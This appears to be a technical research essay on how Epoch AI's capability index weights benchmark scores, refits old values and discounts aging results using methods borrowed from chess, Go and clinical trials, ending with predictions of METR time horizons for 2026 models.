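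What matters here is a benchmark's difficulty, not its age. ARC-AGI dates from November 2019 and WeirdML from January 2025, but their estimated difficulties are the same. Discounting benchmarks by age would have reduced ARC-AGI's influence just when models began to score in the middle of its range.

How much a score reveals about a model's capability also depends on the test's slope. If the two tests were equally noisy, an ARC-AGI score would carry about seven times as much information as a WeirdML score for a model at 145. For a model at 170, where the expected scores are 99% and 88%, the WeirdML score would carry nearly three times as much as the ARC-AGI score. A steep test is precise only over a narrow range of capability, so it is useful for a short time as models improve. Epoch AI's remark that harder benchmarks are more informative about general capability therefore holds only for models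 strong enough to score well above zero on them.

The formula uses only the mean and variance of the score, and it treats the benchmark's difficulty, slope and noise as known. Under the full beta distribution, scores near 0% or 100% carry somewhat more information than the formula gives. If $s$ is 0.1, roughly the typical value under Epoch AI's starting assumptions, a 98% score carries 19% of the information of a 50% score, compared with 8% under the formula. The figure was about 0.6% under the 2025 least-squares method, which treated errors as equally large at every score, so the Bayesian version gives near-perfect scores more influence than they had before.

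One result is that capability estimates now depend on how perfect scores are handled. Tim H (2026) raised this problem in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, two weeks after the change. The likelihood depends on a score $x$ through $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, which is 6.9 at 99.9% and 9.2 at 99.99%. Either percentage is a reasonable substitute for 100%, but using 99.99% raises a model's estimated capability more. This mostly affects strong models with perfect scores on easy tests, so an arbitrary rounding choice on an old benchmark can still change a new model's estimate.

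The weighting also does not account for how well someone ran a test, because the noise $s$ is a single number per benchmark. A score that a developer selected from several runs counts as much as an independent result on the same benchmark, and it counts fully if it is near 50%.

### How new results change old values

In the invented example, R was at 150 because P had scored 27% on the new test. If someone re-ran P and got 35%, the slope of the new test would fall to 0.06 and R would move to 156, even though nobody had re-tested R. Its score would still be 73%, but the estimated position on the scale for a score of 73% on that test would be higher.

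One new result usually causes only small shifts in the real index, because dozens of models connect the main benchmarks. The shifts are likely to be largest for a leading model soon after its release, when its value depends heavily on a few hard tests. The estimated difficulty of those tests depends in turn on the few models that have done well on them.

New results for an anchor model can also change other models' scores. A model at 170 is 40 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or twice the distance between the two anchors. If new results for GPT-5 widened the underlying gap between the anchors by 5% and changed nothing else, the model would drop to about 168, because Epoch AI would still label the wider gap as 20 points. Since the anchors' scores are fixed, they have no published uncertainty, and each interval describes a model's position relative to the anchors. Epoch AI says it may revisit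 the anchors as new models and benchmarks come in.

These revisions are mostly improvements, since later estimates use more data. They are awkward for anyone who made a forecast or set a threshold in ECI points, because a model can reach the specified score without a new test. Keeping a dated copy of each edition solves most of the problem. Forecasters can then name the edition that will be used to judge their forecast, as economists do with growth figures that are later revised.

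### Refitting everything or holding values fixed

Exam boards that add questions to a test have two established methods. In concurrent calibration, they fit the answers from all years together and re-estimate the values for every question and student. In fixed calibration, they keep the published values for the old questions and estimate only what is new. The ECI uses concurrent calibration. An index could instead use fixed calibration by freezing the capability estimates of older models, using them to estimate the difficulty of each new test, and then placing new models.

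If an old model and a new one share a test, a joint refit uses that direct comparison along with all the indirect ones. Later data can also correct an early mistake. But a refit can change all the earlier values, and a faulty new result can distort ones that were sound.

Fixed values keep published scores unchanged and make updates easier, but they also preserve early mistakes. Errors then build up with each new set of tests. If each set adds a random error of 2 points, the expected error after four sets is about 4 points. If the errors are all in the same direction, the total is 8 points. Simple versions of fixed calibration also treat the frozen values as exact, which makes the reported uncertainty too small.

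Epoch AI uses a form of fixed calibration for narrower indices. *Domain-specific ECI* takes the difficulty and slope of each mathematics benchmark from the general index and re-estimates only the models' capabilities, using mathematics scores alone. A model with a mathematics value of 160 and a general value of 155 does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general value of 160. To avoid intervals that are too narrow, Epoch AI repeats the calculation with about 1,000 plausible sets of difficulties and slopes.

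These domain indices cannot show whether mathematics has improved faster than other skills over the long run. If it had, scores on mathematics tests would have risen quickly as general capability grew, and the general fit would have recorded this as steep slopes. A domain index uses those same slopes, so the faster growth disappears from its results. It would still show a sudden jump by one model. A domain index also can't use a test whose difficulty and slope the general index has not estimated. The general index includes almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks and run a new joint fit for that field.

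Both methods assume that a test has the same difficulty for everyone who takes it. In schools, a question becomes easier if it leaks or if teachers begin to prepare students for it. Testing specialists call this item parameter drift. They look for it by comparing each repeated question with the others. If one has become unusually easy, they stop using it to link the tests or treat it as a new question.

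A benchmark's difficulty can also change over time. GSM8K was easier for models trained after November 2023 than for earlier models trained with the same amount of computation, probably in large part because the later models had been trained on such problems. An analyst could enter GSM8K as two tests, one for models from before that date and one for later models, as the ECI does with the two versions of FrontierMath. This avoids the false assumption that GSM8K was equally hard for both groups, but it leaves fewer shared models to connect the periods.

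Comparing tests reveals drift only when some have drifted more than others. If developers had prepared their models equally well for every benchmark, all scores would have risen together, and the whole rise would look like a gain in capability. Ho and colleagues looked for uneven preparation by fitting two groups of benchmarks from 2024 or later, nine on which major developers had reported results and ten on which they had not. Estimated capabilities were only 0.12 units higher on the first group, about a fifth of a year's progress at the rate they measured, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring about recent tests, but it doesn't address older ones such as GSM8K, or preparation that raises scores on both groups.

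The joint refit is better for studying long-run progress, because the early part of the scale had the least data and probably the largest errors. Fixed values suit a public threshold or a contract, as long as someone refits the whole scale at set times and publishes the differences.

### Thin links, hard tests and duplicated tests

The scale depends on models that have taken both older and newer tests. Ho and colleagues checked this dependence in several ways. When they included models with fewer scores, most capability estimates stayed similar, but more were implausibly high or low. Changing the anchor test made little difference. They also ran 100 trials in which they dropped benchmarks at random. The estimated yearly growth of the best models was 0.55 units with all the data, and between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95% of the trials.

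These results are good evidence that the scale does not depend on any single benchmark after 2023. Before 2023, much less data links the models. When Ho and colleagues added about 100 earlier scores, the estimated step from an early GPT-3 model to GPT-4 was 0.6 units, and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was 1.0. Many users had the impression that the first step was larger. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the second step feel smaller, but they also warn that sparse data make the GPT-3 value especially unreliable. Settling the question would take more scores from the early models, because more statistical work cannot do it.

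New tests cause a different problem: most models score near zero on a hard new benchmark, and such scores fit many combinations of difficulty and slope. Suppose the best available model has a capability of 150 and scores 2%. The new test's difficulty would be 169 with ARC-AGI's slope and 199 with WeirdML's. Ho and colleagues think their fit overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests for this reason.

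The mistake does little harm while every score is near zero, because those scores carry little information about the models. It matters when the first model reaches 50%, since that score alone would put the model's capability at 199 instead of 169. In a joint refit, the model's results on other tests bring the estimates for both the model and the new benchmark back down. If an index had already fixed the benchmark's difficulty at 199, the error would affect the estimate for every later model tested on it. A new test's difficulty should not be fixed until several models have scored in the middle of its range.

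The ECI uses one average score per benchmark, while standard IRT uses the answer to each question. MMLU has about 16,000 questions, but its average enters as one number, as would the average on a 50-question test. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves therefore roughly doubles its weight without adding any data.

In the information formula, two halves of a benchmark with the same slope and noise contribute the same term twice, so the standard error falls by about 30%. The Bayesian version estimates noise for each benchmark, so if the halves are noisier because they have fewer questions, each will count for less. This only partly corrects the problem, because much of a benchmark's noise comes from things that affect both halves alike, such as an unsuitable harness, and the fit treats the two errors as independent.

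An exact split is unlikely, but related tests are common. The ECI includes both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and both OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0, which test computer use. Counting each pair as one and a half measurements is easier to justify than counting it as two independent ones. Fitting individual answers would be the proper solution, but many benchmarks publish only averages, so for now an analyst can give related tests a shared weight and see whether the results change.

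### One number for many skills

A model can be better overall than another and still do worse on some benchmarks, which a single capability value can't show. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than its capability value predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which tests whether a model can identify where a photograph was taken, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower.

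Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* measured how much a single number leaves out. It used principal component analysis, a method for finding the weighted sums of test scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first component gave positive and fairly similar weights to all the main benchmarks and accounted for about half the variance. The second was borderline significant, and the rest looked like noise. Models with high values on the second component tended to do well on agentic tasks, which take many steps and involve tools, and poorly on vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest values all belonged to Claude models and the five lowest to OpenAI models.

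Models rank fairly similarly on different benchmarks, even those that test different skills. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

Scores on different benchmarks agree partly because they cover a long period. As Epoch AI notes, models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlation. A single number is therefore safer for comparing a model from 2023 with one from 2026 than for choosing between two rivals released in the same month, which requires scores on the relevant tests.

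Comparisons over long periods have another weakness, because the mix of tests has changed. Older scores come largely from tests of general knowledge, short reasoning questions and school mathematics, while newer scores come increasingly from long tasks in software and computer use. If one underlying ability drives performance on all of these, the change does not matter much. Epoch AI raises the other possibility in its analysis, that the skills are separate and developers have improved them all at once because customers want them all. The scores would look much the same either way. But if the skills are separate, a point gained in 2023 and a point gained in 2026 would represent different kinds of progress, and treating them as equal would be partly a convention.

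Estimating several capabilities for each model, rather than one, requires far more data. A 2026 extension of the ECI estimated four: abstract puzzle solving, scientific knowledge, agentic work and old-style question answering. It predicted held-out scores much better than a single number did. But it had scores for only 6% of the model-test pairs, and repeated runs of the same analysis at first produced different sets of skills. The runs agreed on the skills only after the researchers added two assumptions. The first was an ordering of human groups, for example that experts are at least as good as generalists. The second was that each release in a family of models tends to improve on the last, and by more when the gap between releases is longer. The second assumption brings dates back into the estimates, so any progress over time that they show is partly assumed.

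The link between old and new models also breaks for the question-answering skill. The eight tests that define it most clearly have no results from models released after mid-2024. No current leading model has scores on them, so their positions on this skill come from the assumptions rather than from test results. A single scale hides this gap because it uses other tests in place of the missing ones. Closing the gap would require running the old tests on current models.

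## Deciding how much an old score should count

In the ECI, a score's influence depends on where it falls on the benchmark's curve, not on the test's date. An analyst who trusts old results less has to add a discount weight between 0 and 1. Most formulas for these weights come from other fields, mainly rating chess and Go players and reusing data from earlier clinical trials. Each formula assumes something about what may have changed since the measurement, and that assumption is often wrong for an AI model.

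### A fixed half-life

The simplest discount halves a result's weight at regular intervals:

$$w = 2^{-t/h} = e^{-t/\tau}, \qquad h = \tau \ln 2$$

An old result can be given the weight $w = 2^{-t/h}$, where $t$ is the result's age and $h$ is the half-life. The analyst multiplies each result's term in the fit by $w$. In a least-squares fit the term is the squared error, and in a likelihood fit it is the logarithm of the result's probability. Coulom (2008) tested this weighting in *Whole-History Rating* on games from an online Go server. The best time constant $\tau$ was 400 days, which is a half-life of about 277 days.

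Coulom mainly objects that the method makes uncertainty grow too fast. When a player stops playing, the weights of all their games shrink together, so the variance of the rating doubles with every half-life. With a half-life of one year, a rating with a standard deviation (sd) of 2 points would have an sd of 8 after four idle years and 64 after ten. A player who returns after a long break may therefore see a huge jump in their rating, while very frequent players may feel that theirs is stuck, so no single half-life suits players who are active at different rates.

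### The power prior

Medical researchers face a similar choice when they have data from an earlier trial of the same treatment. Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, proposed this starting point for analysing the new trial:

$$\pi(\theta \mid D_0, a_0) \propto L(\theta \mid D_0)^{a_0}\, \pi_0(\theta), \qquad 0 \le a_0 \le 1$$

Here $\theta$ is the quantity of interest (such as a drug's effect), $D_0$ is the old data, $L$ is the likelihood, and $\pi_0$ describes what the researchers believed before either trial. A power of 0 ignores the old trial, and a power of 1 counts it in full. The new data then update the result in the usual way.

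*Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* describes a power of $a_0$ as including $a_0 \times n_0$ patients from an old trial that had $n_0$. Similarly, a score on 400 questions with a power of 0.25 counts as a score on 100 questions, and its standard error doubles. Raising a likelihood to a power multiplies its logarithm by that power, so exponential decay is a power prior in which the age of the data determines the power.

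The power, or weight, given to old data can decide the conclusion. Ibrahim and Chen analysed a trial of the AIDS drug AZT with 183 patients and borrowed data from an earlier trial with 823. When the old trial had an average weight of 0.02, the estimated treatment effect was −0.12, with a 95% interval from −0.82 to 0.57 (a negative value means fewer patients died or fell ill). At an average weight of 0.53, the estimate was −0.36, with an interval from −0.72 to −0.01, which just excludes zero. Ibrahim and Chen recommend trying several weights, including low and high ones, rather than relying on one.

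### Uncertainty that grows with time

State-space models treat the measured quantity as a hidden value that can change between measurements. An old measurement therefore becomes weaker evidence about the present value, though it remains good evidence about the past. In *Parameter Estimation in Large Dynamic Paired Comparison Experiments*, Glickman (1999) developed a fast method for fitting such a model to large groups of chess players.

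In Glickman's Glicko system, every rating has a rating deviation (RD), which is its standard deviation. *glicko boost*, a description of a later version, gives the original rule for the end of each month:

$$RD_{\text{new}} = \sqrt{RD^2 + c^2}$$

with a maximum of 350. The constant $c$ is the typical size of a month's change in ability. If $c$ were 30, a player with an RD of 50 would have an RD of 58 after one idle month and 115 after twelve. The rating itself would stay the same, but the next few games would move it much further.

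Whole-history rating makes a similar assumption in continuous time. The change in a player's strength between dates $t_1$ and $t_2$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance $w^2|t_2 - t_1|$. The standard deviation grows with the square root of the elapsed time, much more slowly than under exponential decay. For the Go players, the best value of $w^2$ was 14 Elo² per day, which gives a standard deviation of about 71 Elo points over a year.

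Glicko stores only a player's current rating and RD and updates them after new games, whereas Coulom's whole-history rating re-estimates every player's strength at every date from all the games. Suppose players A and B join together and at first play only each other. If A then does well against established opponents, B's rating should rise too, because their early games showed how A and B compared. Whole-history rating would raise it, but Glicko would leave it unchanged. *TrueSkill Through Time* (Dangauthier, Herbrich and colleagues, 2007) extended Microsoft's TrueSkill system to past chess results in a similar way.

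In a whole-history fit, a game from 2001 keeps its full influence on the estimate of a player's strength in 2001 and loses influence only on estimates for later years. A fixed half-life counted from today reduces the game's influence on every estimate, including the one for 2001.

### Turning possible change into a weight

A state-space model implies a discount weight, which is easy to derive. Suppose an old estimate $x_0$ has variance $v$, and the quantity may since have moved by a random amount with mean 0 and variance $q$. If the measurement error and the movement are independent, their variances add, so $x_0$ is an estimate of the present value with variance $v+q$. The power prior reaches a variance of $v/a_0$, because raising a normal likelihood to the power $a_0$ divides its variance by $a_0$. Setting the two equal gives

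$$\frac{v}{a_0} = v + q \quad\Longrightarrow\quad a_0 = \frac{v}{v+q}$$

Chen and Ibrahim (2006), in *The Relationship Between the Power Prior and Hierarchical Models*, proved the same link for clinical trials. In their model, the true effects in the old and new trials both vary around a common mean with variance $\tau^2$ (a different $\tau$ from the one in the decay formula), so the difference between them has variance $2\tau^2$. Their formula is

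$$a_0 = \frac{1}{2\tau^2 n_0/\sigma_0^2 + 1}$$

where $\sigma_0^2$ is the variance between individual patients. Substituting $v = \sigma_0^2/n_0$ and $q = 2\tau^2$ turns it into $v/(v+q)$.

The weight on an old score falls as the measurement becomes more precise, because a possible change since the test adds proportionally more uncertainty to a precise score than to a noisy one. The precise score still contributes more in total, since its information after discounting is $1/(v+q)$, where $v$ is the variance of the old measurement and $q$ is the variance of the possible change. That amount can never exceed $1/q$, so adding thousands of questions to the old test cannot make it dominate the estimate of a quantity that may have changed.

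The table compares the two kinds of discount. Its last two columns assume that the quantity moves with a variance of 4 squared points per year.

| Years since the measurement | Halving every year | Random movement, old sd 2 | Random movement, old sd 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 25% | 33% | 67% |
| 4 | 6% | 20% | 50% |

### A successor with one fresh test

An invented example on the ECI scale shows how the formula works for a new model. The predecessor scores 150 with an sd of 2. Earlier releases in the same line suggest the successor should score 7.5 points higher, and the sd of that gain is 3. One new test of the successor gives 162 with an sd of 4.

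The first step is to move the old estimate to where the successor should be. That gives a forecast of 157.5 with a variance of $2^2 + 3^2 = 13$, or an sd of 3.6. The discount weight on the predecessor's data is 4/13, about 31%. The second step is to average the forecast and the fresh result, each in proportion to one divided by its variance:

$$\frac{157.5/13 + 162/16}{1/13 + 1/16} = 159.5$$

The combined estimate has a standard deviation of 2.7. The old data still supply 55% of the total weight after being discounted to 31% of their original weight, because the older model's score was precise and the new evaluation is noisy.

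| Method | Estimate | Reported sd |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh test alone | 162.0 | 4.0 |
| Old score plus expected gain, discounted | 159.5 | 2.7 |
| Old score discounted, no gain added | 155.4 | 2.7 |
| Old score treated as the successor's own | 152.4 | 1.8 |

The last method is the worst, yet it gives the smallest uncertainty. Discounting the old score without adding the expected gain is better, but the estimate is still about 4 points too low if the expected gain is right, because a lower weight reduces the known bias without removing it.

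The predecessor's score quickly becomes unimportant as new data accumulate. If the new result had a standard deviation of 1, about the precision of sixteen independent tests like the first, the old data's weight would drop to 7% and the estimate would be 161.7.

The old and new results are worth comparing before they are averaged. Here the fresh score is 4.5 points above the forecast, which is within the 5.4-point sd of the difference. If the fresh score had been 180, the gap would have been more than four sds. The formula would still have returned 167.6, which neither source supports, with the same sd of 2.7. A gap that large suggests that the forecast, the test or the stated precision is wrong, and the analyst should find out which.

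### How Arena treats old votes

Arena is a website where users ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. The research group LMSYS launched it as Chatbot Arena in 2023, and a separate company now runs it. Its ratings are based on millions of these votes, so its operators have had to decide how much an old vote should count.

Chatbot Arena began with Elo ratings. After each battle, the rating $R$ changes by

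$$R_{\text{new}} = R + K(S - E)$$

where $S$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $E$ is the win probability that the ratings predicted. This is a discount by number of games. In an even match, one extra rating point raises $E$ by about 0.0014, so each game removes about $0.0014K$ of any earlier error. With a $K$ of 32, an old result loses half its influence after about 15 games. With a $K$ of 4, that takes about 120.

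According to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), ratings varied too much when Elo updated them one battle at a time. LMSYS first averaged the results over 1,000 random orderings of the battles, which removed the extra weight on recent votes. In December 2023 it switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same win-probability formula but fits all the battles at once and ignores their order. LMSYS considered chess methods unsuitable because it had the complete history of every battle and because most models are static, so their performance should not change. *am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) likewise replaces step-by-step Elo updates with a single fit to stabilise the rankings.

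The switch had a drawback, which Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) explain in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*. A score fitted to all the data at once settles on a value when a true one exists, but it loses the ability of a score updated step by step to adapt when the data change. The step-by-step score never settles.

Because companies can change hosted models without notice, LMSYS rated dated versions separately. When it split GPT-4, the March 2023 version had a rating of 1201 and the June version 1152, which implies that the older version would win about 57% of decisive battles between them. This gap alone could not show that GPT-4 had become worse. LMSYS pointed out that its users might have changed in the meantime, and that the March version had never been compared with models added after July. It therefore put the March version back online, and after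 1,000 new votes that version was still performing well.

In July 2025, Arena began to weight battles in inverse proportion to how often each pairing appears, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. New models have few votes at first, and retired models can't collect more, so without this change the most common pairings would dominate the fit. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the published code behind the leaderboards, includes the feature. The weights don't depend on age, so an old battle can count for more than a recent one if its pairing is rarer. The weighting increases variance, and Arena reports wider confidence intervals and more ties as a result.

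Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allows it to retire a model when the public can no longer use it, when there is a newer model in the same series, or when there are cheaper and better alternatives. Retired models don't appear in new battles, but Arena keeps their old votes in the calculation. It explained in August 2025 that a battle between a retired model and a listed one still provides information about the listed one.

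Arena does sometimes treat recent votes differently, usually because something specific may have changed:

- A company may test a model anonymously before its release. Arena then marks the score as preliminary until enough votes have come in after the release, and removes a model released early on the site if the public version turns out to be different.
- In March 2026 Arena gave an older version of the image model grok-imagine-image a dated name and used the undated name for the latest version. It also lists some image models separately when another company hosts them.
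- In July 2026 it recalculated the scores of claude-fable-5 on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. This is a time window, which gives earlier votes a weight of zero. The changelog does not state the reason.

Arena relies on new votes to dilute one possible bias. A company that tests many private versions and releases the best one tends to pick a version whose score was partly luck. Responding to critics, Arena estimated this advantage at about 11 Elo points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that fresh votes reduce it towards zero. If the first 3,000 votes were 11 points too favourable, adding 27,000 unbiased votes of equal weight would leave an error of about 1 point. Dropping the first 3,000 would remove the error immediately, but would also discard a tenth of the data.

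The mix of votes can change too. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into battles. These battles tend to involve longer and harder prompts. Their votes favoured the model on the left and models from the same company as the one used earlier in the chat. Arena added a term to the fit for each bias so it could keep the votes at full weight.

### Does age justify a discount?

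An age discount is most justified when nobody recorded the harness, the token limit or the exact model version, because a result's age is then a rough guide to how much may have changed. Hosted models' results can also drift, as GPT-4's did on the materials tasks, and on Arena the users and their prompts change. If such changes are as likely to raise a score as to lower it, they increase $q$, and $v/(v+q)$ is the right weight for an estimate of present performance.

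However, many changes have a known direction. Better harnesses and larger token budgets usually raise scores, so older results tend to be too low, and lowering their weight removes only part of that error. Gradual decay also handles sudden changes poorly. If a company replaces the model behind a name today, a one-year half-life still gives yesterday's result for the old model 99.6% of its full weight tomorrow, while a two-year-old result for a model that never changed gets only 25%. When the date of a change is known, separate entries for the two versions work much better.

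For a model with fixed weights, $q$ is zero and $v/(v+q)$ is 1 at any age. Coulom similarly says that static ratings are suitable for computer players. Discounting by age would still widen the interval around an old model's value. With a one-year half-life, its standard error would be 2.8 times as large after three years, even though the evidence had not changed. If all the model's scores had the same date and no newer data affected them, the estimate itself would not move.

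The possibility that a hosted model has changed is a weak reason to discount old votes when estimating a trend. Each point on the trend line represents a model at its release, so if the service changed later, early votes are better evidence about that version than recent ones. Giving recent votes more weight would pull the point towards the wrong version. It would also alter the slope of the line and weaken the old results that link early models to later ones.

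An analyst fitting a trend to benchmark scores is equally interested in every period. In a clinical trial, researchers want to know what a drug does for today's patients, so it makes sense that Chen and Ibrahim consider it unnatural to give historical data more weight than current data.

When estimating a new model's performance from its predecessor's, it is reasonable to discount the older data by the time between the two releases. A predecessor released one month before the new model is usually a better guide to it than one released two years before. Once both models are released and fixed, that gap doesn't change, so the predecessor's data in the example above should have a 31% discount weight whether someone does the calculation in 2026 or 2030. A half-life counted from today's date would needlessly reduce that weight every year.

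### Choosing a half-life by prediction

Instead of guessing the weight, analysts can estimate the power $a_0$ from how well the old and new data agree. Shen, Psioda and colleagues (2024) summarise how this estimate behaves with large samples in *Exploring the Connection Between the Normalized Power Prior and Bayesian Hierarchical Models*. As the samples grow, the estimated power goes to zero if the two sources differ at all, and it does not settle at 1 even if they agree perfectly. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) proves the result for perfect agreement in common cases with normal and yes-or-no data.

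The formula for $a_0$ helps explain the second result. The right weight depends on $q$, the variance of changes between one source and the next. A single pair of sources provides only one observed change, which could be small by luck even if $q$ is large. Estimating $q$ well takes many pairs, such as all past cases in which a successor replaced a predecessor.

An analyst can compare half-lives by held-out prediction on past successors. For each successor, the analyst keeps only the results that existed at its release, hides most of its own scores, and predicts the hidden scores with several half-lives, such as three months, six months, one year and two years, and with no discount. The forecasts must include the successor's expected gain. Otherwise a short half-life may score best simply because it reduces the error from leaving the gain out. Judging each half-life by the probability its forecasts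 gave to the actual scores is better than using average error alone, because the weights also determine how confident the forecast is.

The scores an analyst hides to test a half-life should resemble the ones to be estimated. To estimate scores for new models, the analyst hides later results and predicts them from earlier ones. To fill gaps in a historical trend, the analyst hides some of the old models' scores and predicts them from results of all dates. A half-life that works for new models may do badly at filling gaps, where results from the same period are often the most useful.

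Coulom's experiment with Go players is a good model for the procedure. Coulom tuned each method on 726,648 games from November 2000 to May 2005, then tested how well it predicted the winners of 2.3 million later games.

| Method | Treatment of old games | Winners predicted in the later games |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | Each update reduces their influence | 55.12% |
| Glicko | Uncertainty grows with time | 55.52% |
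| TrueSkill | Uncertainty grows with each game | 55.54% |
| Static Bradley–Terry | Full weight | 55.67% |
| Exponential decay | Half-life of 277 days | 55.70% |
| Whole-history rating | Strength varies over time, all games fitted together | 55.79% |

The percentages are low partly because the server matched players of similar strength. Exponential decay beat the static model by only 0.03 percentage points, less than the 0.09 that Coulom required for a statistically significant difference. Giving old games less weight hardly helped, even though many of these players were beginners who improved quickly. Whole-history rating, which keeps every game and models how players' strength changes, did significantly better than both. The 277-day half-life describes Go players on one server, and there is no reason to use it for AI models.

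AI analysts have far fewer cases. A developer's line may contain only five or ten successors, so several half-lives will often predict about equally well. It then makes sense to report the estimate under several weights, following Ibrahim and Chen. In the successor example, halving the standard deviation of the expected gain to 1.5 would raise the discount weight from 31% to 64% and give an estimate of 158.8. Doubling it to 6 would lower the weight to 10% and give 160.7. These estimates differ by 1.9 points, while leaving out the expected gain changes the estimate by 4.1, so an analyst with limited time should spend it estimating the size of the gain.

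## Predicting a new model from its predecessors and a few fresh tests

A new model usually comes out before some of its most useful results. Measuring a time horizon takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and METR doesn't measure every model. An analyst who wants a figure sooner can take earlier models that have both a capability score and a measured horizon, and work out how the horizon rises with capability. A few tests on the new model then give its capability, and the relation found in the earlier models gives its expected horizon. If the analyst publishes the prediction before METR's result comes out, anyone can check the method.

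### From capability to time horizon

Ho and colleagues tried this with models whose 50% horizon METR had measured. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models, chosen at random, and tested it on the rest. The result was

$$\text{horizon in minutes} = e^{3.69C - 4.58}$$

Here $C$ is capability on the paper's original scale, so values from the published ECI don't work in this formula. GPT-5 has a $C$ of 2.65, which gives a predicted horizon of 181 minutes, about three hours. METR has published estimates of 2.3 and 3.4 hours for it. Each increase of 0.19 in $C$ doubles the predicted horizon, so overestimating $C$ by 0.1 makes the prediction about 45% too long.

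On the held-out models, the formula had an $R^2$ of 0.85, so it explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon. If horizons vary as much as they do between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, predictions will still typically be off by a factor of about 1.9. A predicted horizon of three hours could easily turn out to be 1.6 or 5.7 hours.

A single benchmark usually predicts horizons less accurately than the combined scale. Of the 38 benchmarks, 20 shared fewer than five models with METR's data, too few for a test. The median $R^2$ of the other 18 was 0.62, and GPQA Diamond's was 0.75. SWE-bench Verified had a negative $R^2$, which means it was less accurate than guessing the average horizon for every model, although METR's tasks are also mostly about software. Six benchmarks did better than the combined scale, including FrontierMath at 0.97, but none of them had more than 13 models,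 so their high values could easily be luck.

### The predictions for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its report on the model's testing, with a chart of the AECI. The AECI is Anthropic's internal version of the ECI and adds the company's own unpublished benchmarks. Anthropic updated the chart in the card for Claude Opus 4.7. In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistical consultant who had worked with METR and Epoch AI read the values off the chart and used them to fit a straight line to the logarithm of METR's horizons. For the 50% horizon, the line had an $R^2$ above 0.99.

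Donahue (2026) published a rival prediction, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, on the day the Mythos Preview card came out. Donahue estimated capability from developers' published scores and fitted a line to 14 recent models from several companies.

| Model | AECI prediction, 50% and 80% | Donahue's prediction, 50% and 80% | METR's 50% result, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 40.3 and 5.5 hours | 16.4 and 2.7 hours | At least 16 hours (95% interval 8.5 to 55) |
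| Opus 4.7 | 18.8 and 2.6 hours | – | None |

METR had tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and that METR gives no precise estimates above that length. The longest task takes 30 hours, so the consultant had warned that METR would be unable to confirm a 40-hour horizon.

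METR's interval is too wide to rule out either prediction. Its result of "at least 16 hours" slightly favours the higher one, because the lower one is centred on 16.4 hours and puts nearly half its probability below 16. The 80% horizon would be a better test, since the predictions for it, 5.5 and 2.7 hours, are both well within the range of METR's tasks. The Decoder reports figures only for the 50% horizon, which doesn't allow that test.

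Donahue also refitted the line 1,000 times to random 60% samples of the 14 models. Nine in ten predictions were between 14.5 and 21.5 hours. This range is too narrow as a forecast interval because it reflects only the choice of models and leaves out the uncertainty in Mythos Preview's own capability score, which came from ten published results.

The predictions probably differ so much because they rest on different tests. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* offers the best guess that the AECI contains more agentic and coding tasks than Epoch AI's index. That would make it a better guide to METR's software tasks, though outsiders can't check benchmarks that Anthropic hasn't published. The article counts the predicted 80% horizon of about six hours as six months of progress in two months, alongside a similar jump in the AECI itself. But the predicted horizon is the AECI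 value converted into hours, so the two are not separate signs of faster progress. Only METR's measurement could add independent evidence, and the article names it as the result to watch.

Anthropic's first chart also contained a scaling error, which Anthropic fixed in the Opus 4.7 card. The chart assigned 130 to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the June version, which Epoch AI uses. A line fitted to values from a single chart compensates for this error. But anyone who put values from the first chart into a formula based on Epoch AI's index would have overestimated horizons.

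### How the method did on other models of 2026

Two models from February 2026 provide a clearer test. A straight line fitted to the 12 models in Donahue's recent group that came out before 2026 predicts 8.7 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 7.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex. METR measured 12.0 and 5.8 hours, so the first prediction is 27% too low and the second is 22% too high. Making these predictions before the models came out would have been slightly harder, because the capability scores come from an April 2026 fit that included later results.

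| Model | Line through earlier models | Predecessor's horizon, unchanged | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.7 hours | 4.9 hours (Opus 4.5) | 12.0 hours |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 7.1 hours | 5.9 hours (GPT-5.2) | 5.8 hours |

Reusing the predecessor's horizon would have given almost exactly the right value for GPT-5.3 Codex but less than half the measured value for Opus 4.6. The line was moderately wrong for both models, which is a modest argument for using it.

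Part of the error may come from METR's own measurements. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". Still, both errors are much larger than the 9% that Donahue found by leaving out each of the 14 models in turn and predicting it from the others. Most of those models have others both above and below them on the scale, while a new frontier model has others only below it.

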